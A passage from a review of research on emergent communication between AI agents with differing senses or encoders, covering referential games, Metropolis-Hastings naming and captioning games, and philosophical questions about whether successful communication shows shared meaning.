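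With messages of 64 numbers, pairs with different networks found the target in 99.2% of games, compared with 98.6% for pairs with the same network. With messages of 16 numbers, pairs with different networks did worse, finding it in 95.3% of games compared with 99.3%. The networks' similarity, measured by representational similarity analysis, did not significantly predict how well a pair did.

Training still mattered. When the researchers replaced the learned messages with simple clusters of each network's feature vectors, pairs with the same network succeeded about half the time, and pairs with different networks barely did better than guessing. Mahaut and colleagues suspect that training was easy because different networks extract comparable features from pictures, which fits the idea of convergence discussed earlier.

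The differences between networks mattered more for pictures unlike those in training. The table shows results for messages of 64 numbers, including a population in which all seven senders and seven receivers trained together in changing pairs.

| Test pictures | Same network | Different networks | Population of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs of familiar kinds of object | 98.6% | 99.2% | 98.2% |
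| Unfamiliar kinds, such as olive trees or carpenters | 94.8% | 82.2% | 72.2% |
| Scenes and places | 100% | 94.7% | 85.2% |
| Celebrity faces | 98.1% | 48.1% | 38.3% |
| Small, blurry pictures of objects | 80.5% | 25.8% | 27.8% |

Guessing would succeed only 1.6% of the time, so even the lowest figures show that the agents communicated some information. But these figures are averages over very uneven results. The standard deviation for the population on faces was 49 percentage points, which means that some pairs communicated well while others nearly always failed.

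Faces are a hard case because they differ only in detail. Two agents with the same network can refer to any detail it detects, but agents with different networks can refer only to details that both networks detect. Mahaut and colleagues likewise suspect that mixed pairs are less likely to settle on the low-level features that distinguish similar pictures. When all 32 candidates showed the same kind of object, such as magpies, same-network and mixed pairs both succeeded just under half the time.

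All the pairs failed the noise test, which is the desired result. To see what the messages contained, the researchers trained another network to split one sender's messages into separate components. One component responded to black dogs on white backgrounds, including dogs of several breeds and a drawing of one. When the receiver picked the wrong picture, that picture usually showed the same kind of object as the target. In one case, the target was a drawing of a rocket and the receiver chose a photograph of a rocket.

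These messages are not words, however. Changing each number slightly at random lowered accuracy by 22%, and rounding the numbers to 0 or 1 reduced it almost to chance. When the agents instead had to choose one of 256 symbols, mixed pairs succeeded in 71.1% of games and the population in 62.4%. Part of the loss was unavoidable because, with 64 candidates, a distractor will often share the target's symbol, so even a perfect code with 256 equally common symbols would succeed only about 89% of the time. With 8,192 symbols this limit rises above 99%, but the population still reached only 78.5%, so most of the difficulty was in learning to use discrete symbols.

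### A sender that hears and a receiver that sees

All seven networks process photographs, so their agents had different encoders but the same sense. Pitzer and Mihai (2026), in *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities*, trained a sender that heard sounds with a receiver that saw pictures. Their simpler dataset paired each of six shapes, including a circle, a heart and a star, with its own type of sound wave. A second dataset paired photographs with recorded sounds, such as wolves with a dog's bark.

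The sender heard a clip and sent a string of 0s and 1s. The receiver could pick a picture or reply with its own string, and the exchange could continue for up to ten rounds. The researchers trained both agents on whether the receiver picked correctly. For comparison, they trained pairs in which both agents heard sounds. Guessing would succeed about 16% of the time.

| Bits per message | Sound to picture | Sound to sound |
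|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 36% |
| 5 | 70% | 87% |
| 10 | 81% | 82% |
| 30 | 83% | 83% |
| 50 | 85% | 87% |

A one-bit message can divide six equally likely shapes into only two groups, so a receiver that relies on it alone can succeed at most a third of the time. Both kinds of pair came close to this limit. Five bits allow 32 different messages, more than enough for six shapes. Pairs with a common sense used these messages well, but mixed pairs did not and scored 17 points lower.

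Pitzer and Mihai conclude that mismatched perception acts like noise on the channel, so agents need longer messages to compensate. The 17-point gap fits this, but the rest of the table adds little support. The gap almost disappears at 10 and 30 bits, and the two-point gap at 50 bits is too small to interpret. Pairs with a common sense did worse with 10 bits than with 5, and the table gives only the best accuracy for each condition, not the variation between runs. The difference in receivers' uncertainty is more persistent. At every length, mixed-pair receivers spread their probabilities more widely across the candidates, even at 30 bits, where accuracy was equal.

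Pitzer and Mihai also examined what the bits meant. The sender's messages for the same shape were very similar, but no single bit stood for a property. For example, the last bit was normally 0 in messages for the heart, and changing it to 1 reduced success to chance. Yet the bit was also normally 0 for the other shapes, so it did not mean "heart" by itself, only as part of the whole string.

The messages also carried information that the receiver could not use. The pitch of each clip was random and had nothing to do with its shape, but the sender tended to produce similar messages for clips with a low pitch. This pattern was weaker but still present when the receiver saw pictures. The sender still encoded what it heard, and the receiver learned to pick out the part that helped it choose a picture.

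### Conventions private to a pair

Pitzer and Mihai then gave the sender from a mixed pair a new receiver, which heard sounds, as the sender did, and had learned to communicate with a different sender. The table shows the sender's accuracy with both receivers as it trained with the new one. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Epochs of further training | With the old receiver (pictures) | With the new receiver (sound) |
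|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.5% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| 15 | 77.7% | 75.4% |
| 20 | 76.3% | 79.6% |
| 100 | 71.2% | 84.2% |

The new receiver had the same sense as the sender, so differing senses cannot explain the initial failure. The sender did much better with a partner that could not hear, because they had learned their code together. Bit strings are as arbitrary as word forms, so two pairs that train separately will usually assign them to the shapes differently. The new receiver interpreted the sender's strings using a different code it had already learned, so it could do worse than guessing.

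The rapid improvement shows that the sender and the new receiver already distinguished the shapes well and mainly had to agree on strings. But as the sender adapted, it communicated less well with its old partner. After 15 epochs, it communicated about equally well with both. By then, its accuracy with the new receiver rose sharply after the first exchange of messages, and Pitzer and Mihai suggest that the reply helped the sender recognise which partner it had.

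Mahaut and colleagues found the same kind of private code between their vision networks. When pairs trained separately, two senders' messages for the same picture differed about as much as one sender's messages for different pictures. When the senders and receivers changed partners during training, the senders converged on very similar messages. A program trained to recognise new kinds of object from one sender's messages could identify them from the other senders' messages with an average accuracy of 83% to 90%. But in the version with discrete symbols, the researchers noticed that senders tended to keep separate codes and receivers learned them all, as happened when Toquebiau and colleagues fixed the agents' roles.

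A newcomer could also learn an established code. Mahaut and colleagues added an agent with a different vision network to a trained pair or to a trained population of six senders and six receivers, and trained only the newcomer's communication layers. With messages of 64 numbers, every newcomer reached at least 90% accuracy and learned faster than a whole population could from scratch. Four networks that had not been used in the earlier experiments exceeded 95% after one epoch.

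Because the other agents did not change, they could still communicate with each other as well as before. Pitzer and Mihai's sender adapted its messages to the newcomer, and by the end its accuracy with its old partner had dropped by 11 points. Keeping an established code fixed avoids this loss, but the newcomer must do all the adapting. Mahaut and colleagues tried this only with newcomers that saw pictures, so it is still unknown how quickly an agent that hears could join a community of agents that see.

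## Agreeing on symbols without a shared reward

Pitzer and Mihai trained their agents on whether the receiver chose correctly, and the speaker in a language game sees whether the listener points to the right object. Agents can also build a common vocabulary without being told whether an exchange succeeded. In one such method, developed by Tadahiro Taniguchi of Kyoto University and his collaborators, two agents look at the same object, one names it, and the other accepts or rejects the name by checking it against its own perception.

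### A word as a hidden cause

Taniguchi's *Collective predictive coding hypothesis* (2024) starts from predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and revises its internal model when the predictions fail. Suppose a robot looks at apples, squeezes them and drops them. It infers the category "apple", a hidden variable it never perceives directly, because the category explains why a certain colour, hardness and sound tend to occur together.

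Taniguchi then replaces the robot's senses with separate agents. If one agent sees the apple and another hears it drop, a single hidden variable can still explain both percepts, and he proposes that this variable is the shared word. He hypothesizes that languages form because they help a community predict what its members perceive, with each member acting rather like one sense of a larger system. He also uses this idea to explain why language models capture so much about the world without having bodies. In his account, the text they learn from already encodes what people have perceived.

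For one object, let *w* be the sign and let z_A and z_B be the two agents' private percepts. We write the probability of each sign given both percepts as P(*w* | z_A, z_B).

p(w | z_A, z_B) ∝ p(w) × p(z_A | w) × p(z_B | w)

Here p(w) is how common the sign is, and p(z_A | w) is how likely agent A's percept would be if the object had that sign. Each agent calculates its own likelihood from its own categories, which can be bell-shaped distributions over its feature channels. The agents therefore don't need the same channels. But someone has to multiply the two likelihoods, and neither agent can read the other's.

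The formula assumes the shared variable. Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa (2026), in *From joint attention to shared symbols*, derive it from joint attention, which here means that both agents look at the same object. Their percepts are then statistically dependent, because the same object caused both. If the things in the world fall into categories, the category accounts for much of this dependence, so its label can serve as a word. The category doesn't account for all of it. For example, two agents looking at an unusually large apple will both get large readings, but "apple" doesn't convey the size. The derivation assumes a common object and a finite set of categories, and it doesn't explain how agents come to attend to the same thing.

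### Deriving the naming game

The agents can avoid the multiplication with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution that is hard to compute. The algorithm keeps a current value, proposes a new one at random, and either moves to it or stays. If P is the distribution to sample from and Q is the distribution of proposals, the algorithm moves from *w* to *w′* with the following probability.

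min(1, P(w′) Q(w) / (P(w) Q(w′)))

In the long run, each value then appears in proportion to its probability under P. *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models* (Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues, 2022) turned this algorithm into a game between two agents.

1. Both agents look at the same object, and each forms its own percept.
2. The speaker draws a sign *w′* at random according to its own beliefs, p(w | z_S), and utters it.
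3. The listener either accepts *w′* or keeps its current sign *w* for the object.
4. After they have gone through all the objects, the listener updates its categories to fit the signs it now holds.
5. The agents swap roles.

The target P is the probability of a sign w given both the speaker's percept z_S and the listener's percept z_L. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to p(w | z_S) × p(z_L | w), the speaker's belief times the listener's likelihood. The proposals Q come from the speaker's belief alone, so that belief cancels in the acceptance formula. This leaves the ratio p(z_L | w′) / p(z_L | w), where w′ is the proposed sign and w is the current one.

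[p(w′ | z_S) p(z_L | w′) × p(w | z_S)] / [p(w | z_S) p(z_L | w) × p(w′ | z_S)] = p(z_L | w′) / p(z_L | w)

The speaker's terms cancel because each appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so the listener can calculate its probability of accepting from its own percept and categories.

r = min(1, p(z_L | w′) / p(z_L | w))

The speaker's beliefs still matter, because they determine how often it proposes each sign.

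Suppose the listener currently calls a block "tirudo". The listener's percept of the block has a likelihood of 0.05 under "tirudo" and 0.02 under "pamilo". If the speaker says "pamilo", the listener accepts the name with probability 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4. If the listener had started with "pamilo" and heard "tirudo", the ratio would be 2.5, which the rule caps at 1, so it would always accept.

Suppose the speaker gives "pamilo" a probability of 0.7 and "tirudo" 0.3. Multiplying these by the listener's likelihoods gives 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 for "pamilo" and 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 for "tirudo", so "pamilo" should have a probability of 48%. In the game, a listener that holds "tirudo" switches in 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of rounds, and one that holds "pamilo" switches in 30%. Switches in the two directions balance when the listener holds "pamilo" 28 / (28 + 30) = 48% of the time, which matches the probability above.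 A listener that accepted every proposal would only copy the speaker and hold "pamilo" 70% of the time. If both words were equally common, a listener that ignored the speaker would choose "pamilo" with a probability of 0.02 / 0.07, or 29%.

The game has no distractors, no guessing, and no penalties for rival words like those in the games of Botoko Ekila and colleagues. It still needs outside information, however. In those games, the speaker points to the topic after a failure, while here the listener knows the topic before it hears the word. Taniguchi and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that infants learn to share attention early and that children rarely learn words from explicit correction. Vogt and Smith also made the second point in criticizing guessing games. The assumption may be hard for robots to meet, because they would have to work out from a gesture or a gaze which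 object the other robot means.

### When the result is exact

The 2022 paper proves that, under several conditions, the game is a Metropolis-Hastings sampler for the signs, percepts and categories of both agents together. The agents then reach the same result as a single system with access to both sets of percepts.

- The speaker draws its signs from its exact beliefs, and the listener computes exact likelihoods.
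- Given the sign, the two agents' percepts are independent of each other.
- Each agent also draws its percepts and the parameters of its categories from their exact distributions.
- The game continues for long enough, since a finite number of rounds gives only an approximation.

The proof doesn't require the agents to swap roles, although role swapping was crucial to agreement in Toquebiau and colleagues' experiments.

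The two-agent proof doesn't cover larger groups, and neural networks don't meet its condition about exact draws because they learn by gradual adjustment. *Recursive Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game* (Inukai, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2023) extended the game to any number of agents, using a method that approximates the same inference. In 2026, Taniguchi and colleagues tested a simpler version, which pairs agents at random, on populations of up to 16. They gave all the agents the same initial labels, which removes much of the difficulty of agreeing on names. They state that their experiments do not establish that such games converge in general.

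### Digits, fruit and people

The 2022 experiments used 10,000 images of handwritten digits and 2,350 photographs of ten kinds of fruit and vegetable. One agent saw each picture upright and the other saw it rotated, by 45° for the digits and 25° for the photographs. Each agent had ten signs and learned its own visual features from the pixels. In the table, "grouping" is how well an agent's signs match the true kinds of object, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. "Agreement" is how often the two agents use the same sign, on a similar scale. The figures are averages over ten runs, and a range means the two agents had different scores.

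| Rule | Digits: grouping | Digits: agreement | Fruit: grouping | Fruit: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis-Hastings | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.76–0.77 | 0.92 |
| Listener accepts every sign | 0.65–0.68 | 0.81 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.58 |
| No communication | 0.65–0.68 | 0.04 | 0.64–0.65 | −0.08 |
| One system with both percepts | 0.81 | – | 0.74 | – |

Agents that followed the rule categorised the pictures better than agents that learned alone, without being told the correct categories. They came close to the single system, as the theory predicts. On the fruit, agents that accepted every sign did worse than agents that learned alone, because they also adopted their partner's mistakes. The agents' perception differed only mildly, since a rotated picture contains almost the same information as an upright one.

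People may follow a similar rule. Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game*, had ten pairs of people sort coloured circles into categories and take turns naming them with the letters A to E. The listener pressed a button to accept or reject each name. The researchers calculated the probability *r* that the algorithm would have accepted each name, then fitted a straight line relating *r* to the listeners' decisions.

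actual probability of accepting = 0.51 × r + 0.48

People were more likely to accept a name when the algorithm would have accepted it, and the algorithm predicted their choices better than four simpler rules, including one with a constant probability of acceptance. But they accepted about half the names that the algorithm would almost certainly have rejected. The researchers had instructed participants to work together and told them that sharing names was crucial, which may have encouraged this. Both partners also saw the same colours, and the researchers excluded people with colour blindness, so the experiment doesn't show how people with different senses would behave.

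### From names to captions

The same game can use whole sentences instead of names from a small set. Matsui, Yamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Metropolis-Hastings Captioning Game*, played it with two networks that could already describe pictures in English. One had learned from COCO, a collection of photographs with detailed human-written descriptions, and the other from web images and their accompanying text. In each round, the speaker proposed a caption, and the listener accepted it or kept its own. The agents then trained on the captions they held.

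This version is approximate because no one can calculate a network's exact probabilities over all possible sentences. Matsui and colleagues approximated them with the network that writes the speaker's captions, so the speaker's terms cancel only to the extent that the captions the speaker tends to write are also the ones that best fit its percepts.

The rule mainly protected the agents from forgetting. On its own kind of photograph, the COCO agent's score for overlap with human captions fell from 31.6 to 20.8 after the game, while the score of an agent that accepted every caption fell to 9.6. Both agents also learned from their partners. The COCO agent at first described an invitation card with a bee as a white bird, and later used "honeybee" and "vector illustration", which were not in its original data. Since these agents began with English, the experiment shows how they exchange knowledge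 but does not show how a language begins.

### Photographs seen through different encoders

Ochiai and colleagues used the captioning game to study agents that start without a language and see differently. Each agent had a fixed vision network and a small text network that started with random parameters. Messages were five tokens long, drawn from a vocabulary of 100, so there were ten billion possible messages, and none meant anything at first.

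The agents trained on about 118,000 COCO photographs, and each agent saw its own randomly cropped and flipped version of every photograph. The speaker and the listener each wrote a message for the photograph. The listener compared how likely its percept was under the two messages, applied the acceptance rule, and trained on the message it chose. Part of this training taught it to match each message to the correct photograph, which encouraged the agents to distinguish photographs without any reward for being understood.

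The researchers compared three pairs of encoders. In one pair, both agents had the same DINOv2 network. In another, one agent had a smaller version of DINOv2. In the most different pair, one agent had DINOv2 and the other had MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures. The table shows averages over three runs on 5,000 new photographs.

| Encoders | Encoder similarity | Message similarity | Image-to-text retrieval | Text-to-image retrieval | Shared messages |
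|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same DINOv2 | 1.000 | 0.937 | 92.3% | 75.5% | 78 |
| Large and small DINOv2 | 0.417 | 0.872 | 87.6% | 62.0% | 47 |
| DINOv2 and MAE | 0.074 | 0.673 | 59.0% | 35.5% | 11 |

Both similarity columns come from representational similarity analysis. The distance between two photographs' messages is the share of the five positions in which their tokens differ. In image-to-text retrieval, an agent has a photograph and must pick its partner's message for that photograph from ten messages. In text-to-image retrieval, it has the message and must pick the photograph from ten. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time in both. A message counts as shared if both agents gave it to the same photograph at least ten times.

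Every measure fell as the encoders became less similar. Mahaut and colleagues found no significant link of this kind, but their agents sent continuous numbers and trained on a common objective. Three encoder pairs are also too few to establish a general relation. Still, even the DINOv2 and MAE agents did much better than agents that never accepted a message, whose message similarity was below 0.05 in every pairing.

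Moderate mismatch reduced the number of shared messages by 39%, but the remaining ones were about as specific as before. Ochiai and colleagues could not tell whether the mismatch made the messages more precise or only removed those that depended on features one encoder could not detect. With DINOv2 and MAE, the messages became much coarser, and a typical shared message covered photographs of the equivalent of 21 equally common kinds of object, compared with 9 or 10 for identical encoders.

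### A vocabulary that favours one agent

The DINOv2 and MAE agents' messages reflected one encoder more than the other. The table shows how well the distances between messages matched the distances between photographs in each encoder.

| Messages from | Match with DINOv2 | Match with MAE |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 agent | 0.134 | 0.063 |
| MAE agent | 0.112 | 0.078 |
| MAE agent without communication | 0.032 | 0.298 |

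When the MAE agent developed messages alone, they followed its own visual space. After it played the game, its messages matched its partner's encoder better than its own. The shared vocabulary therefore lost much of the structure that the agent expressed alone.

The acceptance rule could produce such a tilt, but Ochiai and colleagues did not test for the cause. An agent whose likelihoods differ sharply between messages rejects more proposals and so has more influence. In the earlier example, if the listener's likelihood for "pamilo" were 0.001 instead of 0.02, the probability of "pamilo" would drop from 48% to about 4%. The drop would be the same whether the listener was certain because its sensors were better or because its model was overconfident.

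The imbalance also appeared in image-to-text retrieval. The DINOv2 agent matched the MAE agent's messages to photographs 70.3% of the time, but the MAE agent did so with the DINOv2 agent's messages only 47.7% of the time. In text-to-image retrieval, however, the MAE agent did slightly better, at about 38% against 33%. The evidence that the agents understand each other unequally is therefore weaker than the evidence that their messages follow one agent's visual space.

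### Changing the acceptance rule

Ochiai and colleagues tested whether the rule itself mattered by replacing it in the pairing of large and small DINOv2. In the table, "visual information" is the share of the variation in one agent's visual features that a simple predictor can recover from the other agent's messages, minus the share it recovers from shuffled messages.

| The listener accepts | Message similarity | Visual information | Image-to-text retrieval | Text-to-image retrieval |
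|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the Metropolis-Hastings rule | 0.872 | 0.286 | 87.6% | 62.0% |
| By its own picture–text matching score | 0.718 | 0.099 | 67.8% | 38.3% |
| Everything | 0.774 | 0.037 | 52.8% | 15.8% |
| At random, equally often | 0.011 | 0.009 | 47.8% | 10.0% |
| Nothing | 0.042 | 0.039 | 27.0% | 9.8% |

Agents that accepted every proposal agreed well, but they ended up with an average of only 3.5 distinct messages for the 5,000 photographs, compared with 90.8 under the Metropolis-Hastings rule. Agents that accepted proposals at random, at the same rate as under that rule, produced messages with almost no visual information. Agents therefore benefited from rejecting the right proposals, not just from rejecting some.

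The image-to-text figures probably overstate how well the weaker rules perform. With 3.5 distinct messages on average, an agent picking one of ten candidates could be right at most 35% of the time, because it can't tell identical messages apart. The reported 52.8% suggests that the test often counted a tie between identical messages as correct. Text-to-image retrieval doesn't have this problem, and the gap between the rules is larger there.

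The researchers left out a fourth run, in which the agents that accepted everything ended up repeating a single token. This exclusion does not favour their method, because agents that followed the Metropolis-Hastings rule did slightly better in that run than in the others, and accepting everything failed worst there.

### An approximate rule

The agents of Ochiai and colleagues depart from the exact algorithm. As in Matsui and colleagues' game, the speaker's terms cancel only if its text network prefers the messages that best fit its percepts. At the start of training, the rank correlation between these two preferences was −0.03, so the rule had almost no justification then. After 40 rounds, the correlation had risen to about 0.77.

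The listener also doesn't keep a sign between rounds. Each time, it writes a new message and makes a single decision. In the "pamilo" example, a listener that starts from its own beliefs has a 29% chance of holding the word. A single decision raises this to 40%, still below the correct 48%. Training on the chosen messages may bring the agents closer over many rounds, but the proof for the original game no longer guarantees it.

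The study also did not include agents trained on a shared reward, so it doesn't show whether agents do worse without one. It tested two agents at a time, on one collection of photographs, using only vision, so nobody yet knows whether the method would work between an agent that sees and one that hears. Because the encoders stayed fixed, the agents could learn new messages but not change how they perceived the photographs, whereas Steels and Belpaeme's colour agents adjusted their categories as they talked.

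## What successful communication shows about shared meaning

Researchers usually judge a vocabulary by whether the listener finds the right object, and the agents that invented "demoxu" succeeded in 99.65% of games. But a listener can find the right object for the wrong reason, as robot C did when it identified the red block by its weight. So agents with a high success rate may still mean different things by the same word.

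### Why use leaves meaning open

Quine made a general argument of this kind in his 1960 book *Word and Object*. A linguist who translates an unknown language can rely only on the speakers' behaviour. Quine argued that the linguist could write several translation manuals that contradict one another and still fit everything the speakers say and do, or ever would say and do. He called this the indeterminacy of translation and thought no further fact made one manual the right one.

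No amount of evidence can decide between Quine's rival translation manuals, because someone who points at a rabbit also points at undetached rabbit parts, whatever else is in the scene. Differences between the agents' word meanings are usually easier to detect. In an example from Steels and Belpaeme, one agent takes a word to mean "bright" and another takes it to mean "yellow". They understand each other as long as the brightest object is also the only yellow one, but fail when a bright blue object appears. In practice, the agents may never encounter a scene that reveals the difference.

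While communication succeeds, agents cannot discover by themselves that they mean different things by the same word. Steels and Kaplan explain in *Situated Grounded Word Semantics* that feedback shows an agent only which object a word referred to. So the word "va" could keep three meanings in their Talking Heads experiment until the researchers moved the object it referred to.

### Two meanings of "small"

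Suppose two agents have learned "small" from square tiles with sides of about 2 cm. One agent measures only area, and its concept has a mean of 4 cm² and a deviation of 1 cm². The other measures only width, and its concept has a mean of 2 cm and a deviation of 0.25 cm. These concepts match for squares, because increasing the sides of a 2 cm square to 2.25 cm adds about 1 cm² of area. The table uses the similarity formula of Botoko Ekila and colleagues, which gives an object at the mean a score of 1.

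| Scene | Object | Area agent's score | Width agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares only | 2.25 cm square | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Squares only | 3 cm square | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Squares only | 4 cm square | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Square and strip | 2.5 cm square | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Square and strip | Strip, 2 cm wide and 8 cm tall | 0.00 | 1.00 |

When all the tiles are squares, both agents choose the same tile. When the strip is added, the area agent uses "small" for the square, but the width agent points to the strip because it considers the strip a perfect example of "small".

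If one game in 1,000 on average contains a revealing strip, the agents have a 37% chance of seeing none in 1,000 games. Any failures these strips caused would also be hard to notice, because the agents that invented "demoxu" failed in three or four games out of 1,000 anyway.

An agent with both sensors can correct itself. Under the rules of Botoko Ekila and colleagues, every channel that can single out the topic on its own gains weight, so an agent that has seen only squares would give full weight to both area and width. It would score the strip at 0.50 and the square at 0.12 and wrongly choose the strip. Each such failure raises the weight of area and lowers the weight of width. If width started at a weight of 0.99, three failures would make the agent choose the square.

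The agent that measures only width cannot make this correction, because it has no area channel. Such hidden differences are therefore most likely to last in mixed-sensor populations, where listeners already understand many words they would not have chosen themselves.

### Swapping the colours of cubes and cylinders

Botoko Ekila and colleagues used a set of images called CLEVR CoGenT to test whether their agents' words depended on a coincidental link between shape and colour. In these biased scenes, described earlier, cubes and cylinders never shared a colour (in training, for example, cylinders could be red but cubes could not), while spheres could have any colour. Test set A kept the training colours, and test set B swapped those of the cubes and cylinders.

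| Test set | Communicative success | Linguistic coherence | Words in use per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (familiar combinations) | 99.63% | 93.50% | 47.63 |
| B (new combinations) | 99.62% | 93.51% | 47.58 |

If a listener had taken "red" to mean partly "cylinder", a request for a red cube in set B would have made it more likely to choose a cylinder, even though none of the cylinders were red. The results were almost identical, so such confusions did not matter for the words the agents used.

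The test was milder than it may seem, though, because the agents had already seen red spheres as well as red cylinders. The swap also affects only words that depend on colour or shape, and not a word like "demoxu", which depends entirely on size. The published results do not separate the affected words from the rest.

Swapping colours also left the size channels correlated. All the objects in both test sets are cubes, spheres or cylinders that are about as wide as they are tall, so an object with a larger area also has a larger bounding box. One agent could link "demoxu" to area and another to the bounding box, and swapping colours would not reveal the difference, but a test with long, thin objects would.

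Even thin objects could not distinguish an object's area from the share of the image it covers, because the two differ only by a constant factor when all images are the same size. The difference would matter only if the agents saw images of another size.

### Meaning as a meeting of minds

Warglien and Gärdenfors (2011), in *Semantics, conceptual spaces, and the meeting of minds*, argue that meaning arises when people's private representations become compatible enough for the purpose of their conversation, even if their concepts are not the same. They compare this to bargainers shaking hands on a contract whose terms each may interpret differently.

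They describe such a meeting as a fixpoint, a value that a function leaves unchanged. Suppose a child points at a toy and an adult looks for it. The child keeps correcting the adult until the adult is looking at the toy, the child can see this, and the adult believes she has found what the child meant. At that point, neither has a reason to change anything.

For a conversation, the function takes the current states of both minds and gives their states after another exchange. Suppose Anna and Ben are working out what counts as a "mild" curry, each using a private spiciness scale from 0 to 1. If x₁ is Anna's current value and x₂ is Ben's, each exchange changes them as follows.

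(x₁, x₂) → (0.5x₂ + 0.1, 0.8x₁ + 0.1)

If both start at 1, they move to 0.6 and 0.9, then to 0.55 and 0.58, and eventually settle at different values, 0.25 and 0.30.

Warglien and Gärdenfors use a theorem that L. E. J. Brouwer published in 1910. It shows that any continuous function from a convex and compact space (compact here means closed and bounded) to itself has at least one fixpoint, a point that the function maps to itself. In this setting, continuity means that similar thoughts lead to similar reactions. So if people's mental spaces are convex and compact and language preserves similarity, a meeting point exists even between two people whose spaces differ.

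However, the existence of a fixpoint guarantees little. If Anna and Ben ignored each other completely, their values would never change, so every pair of values would be a fixpoint. The theorem also does not show that a conversation will reach a fixpoint, or that the fixpoint will be useful.

Warglien and Gärdenfors rely on the outside world to expose misunderstandings, because people face consequences when their words do not fit it. In one example, a mother says that an adult is older than a certain adolescent. Her child, who confuses "older" with "taller", nods, so she thinks they understand each other. The misunderstanding becomes apparent when the adolescent arrives and turns out to be tall. Until then, the mother and child are in the same position as the two agents before they see the strip.

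Evidence from colour naming suggests that people can communicate even when their private standards for colour words are quite different. In a commentary on the colour experiments, Webster and Kay reported that the wavelengths people choose as pure green span more than 80 nanometres, even within one language group, so one person's pure green can be another's pure yellow or blue. Steels and Belpaeme replied that people who often talk to each other, such as a family or a team of architects, probably align their colour terms more closely, but acknowledged that there was almost no data on this.

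They also explained that "sufficiently shared" categories meant ones coordinated well enough for successful communication. This is a reasonable goal for an engineer, but it makes success part of the definition of sharing, so success cannot be independent evidence that the categories are alike.

### Naming what both can see

Harnad objected that language did not evolve for the task in these games. If two people are looking at the same objects, one can indicate an object to the other by pointing. In Harnad's view, the great advantage of language is that people can learn new categories by instruction instead of by trial and error.

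Harnad also argued that the games do not test categorisation properly. A speaker in a guessing game only has to tell the topic apart from the other objects in view, which is a relative judgement. A forager who finds a single mushroom has to decide whether it is edible with nothing to compare it with. Foragers learn such categories from the consequences of their mistakes, and Harnad thought that naming them afterwards was fairly trivial.

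Robot A can use "red" to single out an orange block beside a blue one, but it would be wrong to call the orange block red if the block stood alone. The agents' concepts score each object separately, but the agents never learn from the game how high a score must be for a word to apply.

Steels and Belpaeme answered that they were trying to explain only how categories become coordinated, not the whole of language. They argued that drawing attention to something is a basic function of language, and that animals' alarm calls already have it. If two people are gathering mushrooms and one says "don't eat the yellow ones", they are playing a guessing game. Words also have advantages over gestures, which are easy to misread and require both people to see the same scene. As for absolute categories, they held that categorising always depends on a task and a context. For example, the word "yellow" doesn't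 help if all the mushrooms are yellow.

Their mushroom example partly supports Harnad. The speaker combines "yellow" with other words into a rule that the listener can apply to mushrooms neither person has found yet. By contrast, agents in a guessing game exchange single words about objects in front of them. The learner with a tutor interpreted phrases of up to four words, but it too always had the object in view.

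Kira's robots came closer to what Harnad wanted. One robot could recognise objects such as crates by using another robot's classifiers, without examples of its own. Differences in private meaning matter more here, because the receiver has no crate in view to check its understanding against.

### What pointing supplies before any word exists

Harnad's remark about pointing is also relevant to the games, because their agents can point successfully before they have any words. In the experiments of Botoko Ekila and colleagues, the program implements pointing by giving each agent its own feature vector for the topic, so the agents never mistake which object the other means. They also divide the scene into the same objects, treat a word as referring to exactly one of them, and recognise success and failure.

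This feedback is a lot of help. Identifying one object among ten takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits of information, and every completed game supplies all of it, whether or not the word itself identified the object. Wang and Gong, two other commentators on the colour experiments, thought such feedback was close to mind-reading. They pointed out that listeners in real conversations often get no hint of what a speaker meant, or a misleading one.

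*Semantic Generalisation and the Inference of Meaning* points out that agents would hardly need words if they could transmit meanings directly. The guessing games still need words because pointing reveals only the object, and only after the listener has had to rely on the word. In the naming game of Taniguchi and colleagues, the listener knows the object before it hears the word, so it can learn from the word only how the speaker classifies that object.

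Pointing also leaves several meanings open. Loetzsch (2014), in *Lexicon Formation in Autonomous Robots*, describes a robot that refers to a pink toy monkey. The robot might have recognised the toy as a monkey, as something pink or as the closest object, and pointing at it would confirm all three. Loetzsch found that the most common methods of learning words scaled badly and could not handle what physical robots perceive.

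Agents may also disagree about what counts as a single object. The philosopher Edmond Wright objected that the colour experiments assumed that agents agree on this. Steels and Belpaeme accepted the objection and reported that two of their robots quite often drew object boundaries differently because of the light or the viewing angle. They thought that agents could learn to agree on objects through conversation too, but they had not built this into the colour experiments.

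Mistaken pointing would damage concepts directly. Suppose "small" should have a mean of 0.20 and a deviation of 0.05 on the size channel, but the listener sometimes learns from the wrong object. If the wrong objects have a mean size of 0.60 and the same deviation, the concept changes as follows.

| Examples that are the wrong object | Mean | Deviation | Score for size 0.20 | Score for size 0.35 |
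|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| 30% | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

With 10% errors, the concept becomes much broader but still fits the small object better. With 30%, the listener prefers the medium-sized one. The preference switches at about 19%, when the mean passes the halfway point between the two sizes.

Errors do the most harm early on. If an agent's second example of "small" is a wrong object of size 0.60, the mean jumps from 0.20 to 0.40. After 1,000 correct examples, the same error would move the mean by only 0.0004. This fits Steels and Belpaeme's report from other studies that too much error keeps a shared language from starting, but an established language can withstand it. Botoko Ekila and colleagues tested noisy sensors but not mistaken pointing, so their results do not show how many pointing errors their method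 could tolerate.

### Measuring use and representation separately

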